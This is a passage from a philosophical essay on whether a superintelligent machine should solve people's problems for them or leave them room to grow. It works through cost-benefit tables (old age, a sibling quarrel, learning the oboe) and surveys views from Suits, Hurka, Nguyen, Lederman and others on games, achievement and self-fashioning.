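To apply the rule, we need to compare what it costs to wait for people to solve a problem with what they gain by solving it. Suppose that *w* is the value of one unit of growth. The machine should then act at once if:

cost of waiting > *w* × growth people would gain

Suppose we treat old age as a fatal disease, and people would take ten years longer than the machine to find a cure. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, 365 million people would die during the delay. If each life counts as 1,000 units, the loss is 365 billion units. If a million researchers each gained 50 units of growth from the work, the gain would be only 50 million. Now suppose that a woman needs ten years to learn to play Mozart well on the oboe. She would lose 3 units a year by not being able to play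 him yet, and gain 50 units of growth. The table also includes a quarrel between the volunteer and her brother, which they would take six months to make up and which the machine could end tonight by telling each of them exactly what to say.

| Problem | Cost of waiting | Growth from solving it themselves | The machine should act if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 365 billion | 50 million | 7,300 |
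| The quarrel | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Learning the oboe | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

With any weight between 0.6 and 7,300, the machine should cure old age and let the woman learn the oboe, as most people would expect. To justify leaving old age to the researchers, we would have to value each researcher's growth at more than 365 lives. The exact weight matters in cases like the quarrel, because people who agree about the other two could easily disagree about whether a brother and sister should work it out for themselves.

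A pure instrumentalist sets *w* at zero once the machine is completely reliable. The machine should then act in all three cases, because waiting always does some harm. Without some weight for what people do themselves, the second half of Yudkowsky's rule would make no difference, and the machine would have to fix everything. So anyone who accepts the rule as written must either reject the view that growth is only a means or have some other reason to care who solves a problem.

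People can have reasons other than growth for doing things themselves. The woman may enjoy practising the oboe so much that she doesn't mind waiting for the skill, in which case even an instrumentalist would leave her alone. To separate the two views, we need a learner who finds scales tedious and would enjoy the finished skill just as much if it came from the machine. People may also want to make a decision themselves because it is theirs to make. A village that votes on where to put its new bridge may learn nothing by voting, and still object if a machine decides. The rule protects both the vote and the woman's practice, but only the practice involves growth.

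The sum also treats the researchers' growth and the patients' lives as if they belonged to the same person. The woman bears the consequences of her own slow progress, but patients would die because of the researchers' slow progress. Many people would therefore refuse to count anyone's growth against a stranger's life, whatever the value of *w*, and the rule could reasonably include that limit.

With disease, however, the machine may not have to choose. It could release the cure tonight but withhold the explanation, so that biologists could spend the next ten years working out why the cure works. No one would die of the delay, and the biologists could grow as much as they otherwise would have. This is Bostrom's bottle of champagne. But the biologists would know that the machine already had the answer and that no patient was waiting for it, which would make their research rather like a game.

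Yudkowsky thinks people would still have things outside themselves to care about, including friends, family, truth, art and freedom. But no solvable problem would be left that was so urgent that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine solved it. His essay leaves open what people would do instead, but it belongs to a series, *Fun Theory*, which asks how much fun the universe could contain and whether we would ever run out. The series description also presents it as part of an answer to religious defences of suffering. If someone can describe a world with plenty of worthwhile challenges and no shipwrecks, Hick's claim that people need the shipwrecks becomes harder to defend.

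### Whether games are enough

In the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people with no needs left to meet could still find purpose in games, which he defined as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman prefers to call them artificial projects, since they include Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions to the South Pole as well as chess. The philosopher John Danaher follows Suits in *Automation and Utopia*. According to Lederman, Danaher thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hurry to make ourselves unnecessary in the workplace.

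The obvious objection is that nothing important depends on the result. If the volunteer misjudges a wave during a race on a safe coast, she only finishes lower in the race.

Hurka answers part of this in "Games and the Good", where he argues that playing a game well can be good in itself because it is difficult, even though the goal is trivial. In golf, nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but getting it there in four strokes takes skill, planning and self-control. On this view, the volunteer's race could be as valuable for its difficulty as an equally difficult rescue, though the rescue would also save lives. Bradford's view of achievement supports the same conclusion, but a player still seems to need some reason for choosing that particular difficulty.

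C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between two ways of playing may supply one. In *achievement play*, a person plays because she wants to win. In *striving play*, she takes on the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. A striving player tries hard and would be annoyed if someone let her win, but the next morning she may not care who won. She still has a reason to play when nothing depends on the result, because she never wanted the result for its own sake. She chose the difficulty because she enjoys it or finds it absorbing. An instrumentalist can approve of her games as a source of pleasure, but will see no point in the player's getting better unless it makes the games more enjoyable.

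Alexander raises a different difficulty. Weight-lifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has a hidden talent or which way of training works best. He suspects that if a computer could read a man's genes and predict exactly what he would lift after two years, competitions would come down to who missed the fewest training sessions. That may make them less exciting to watch, but it seems less serious for the lifter, who still has to do the training. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher knows that she will play the Mozart concerto in six years still has six years of practice to do, and she can still be pleased when she finally plays it.

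So far, people have kept playing games after machines surpassed them. Lederman points out that chess is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and that the Greeks held running races long after domesticating the horse. But he also sympathises with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google's program in 2016 and later retired, saying that there was now an entity nobody could defeat. Sedol sounds like an achievement player, who wanted to be the best, whereas someone who played Go for the struggle would have had less reason to stop.

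Games might not be enough for everyone. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, replied that most people need objectives that matter beyond a game, and that only someone who spends all day with academics would think otherwise. Lederman answered that academics are, if anything, unusually dependent on their work, and that he loves rock climbing even though he isn't very good at it. Another reader had been happily retired for more than four years, enjoying films, books and video games. None of this is strong evidence. Even the happy retiree lives in a world where other people's work is necessary, and he presumably did his share before he retired.

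Games can also develop some virtues better than others. Players can learn patience, generosity towards the people they beat, and honesty, which they would practise often if anyone could secretly ask a machine for help. But games would give them no occasion for compassion towards people in serious trouble. Safe games would also leave little room for courage, though Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the machines, where a climber who fell into a crevasse on Everest could die. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if the dying climber changes his mind and calls for help. Climbers could agree on a safe word in advance, though those who wanted real danger might refuse to have one. Such a zone would bring back real stakes, but mostly for the person who chose to enter it. It would do little for the volunteer who wants to be brave for somebody else's sake, since she would need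 a stranger to be in danger and couldn't decently hope for that.

Lederman thinks one real task would remain, which he calls self-fashioning. People would still have to become themselves, with their own kind of patience, modesty, humour and taste, and he regards a character as something like a work of art. This task is less secure than he suggests if human nature becomes malleable, as Bostrom imagines, because a machine could presumably design a more charming character for a person than she could form herself. But she would not have made that character, just as the prayers of Mill's automatons are arguably not prayers. This is the constitutive view of growth applied to a whole personality. It gives her a reason to turn down the machine's design that doesn't depend on how useful or good her own efforts turn out to be.

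Almost everyone in this debate would want the machine to cure diseases, but they disagree about what else it should provide and what people would be right to miss.

| View | What the machine should provide | What it should leave alone | What people should regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is only a means | Everything people need, and any skill they would enjoy using | Practice that people enjoy | Nothing, if they are just as happy |
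| Developed capacities are good in themselves (Hurka) | Cures, and knowledge and skill for those who want them | Enough difficult things to do | Abilities that nobody develops or uses |
| Improving is good in itself (Dewey) | Cures, and teaching in place of finished skill | Whatever people can learn for themselves | Reaching a point where they can't improve |
| Growth is part of acting well (Aristotle) | Cures and safety | Friendships, promises and the forming of character | The loss of chances to be brave, but not enough to want the dangers back |
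| People owe it to themselves to develop (Kant and Johnson) | The means to whatever ends people choose | Each person's choice of what to develop | People who make nothing of themselves |
| People realise their nature by meeting needs (Marx) | An end to suffering | Ordinary needs that people can meet for one another | No longer being of use to strangers |
| Service is good, but its end is no loss on balance (Lederman) | Whatever meets a serious need | Self-fashioning, chosen projects and small acts of care | The end of service, as people regret a dying dialect |
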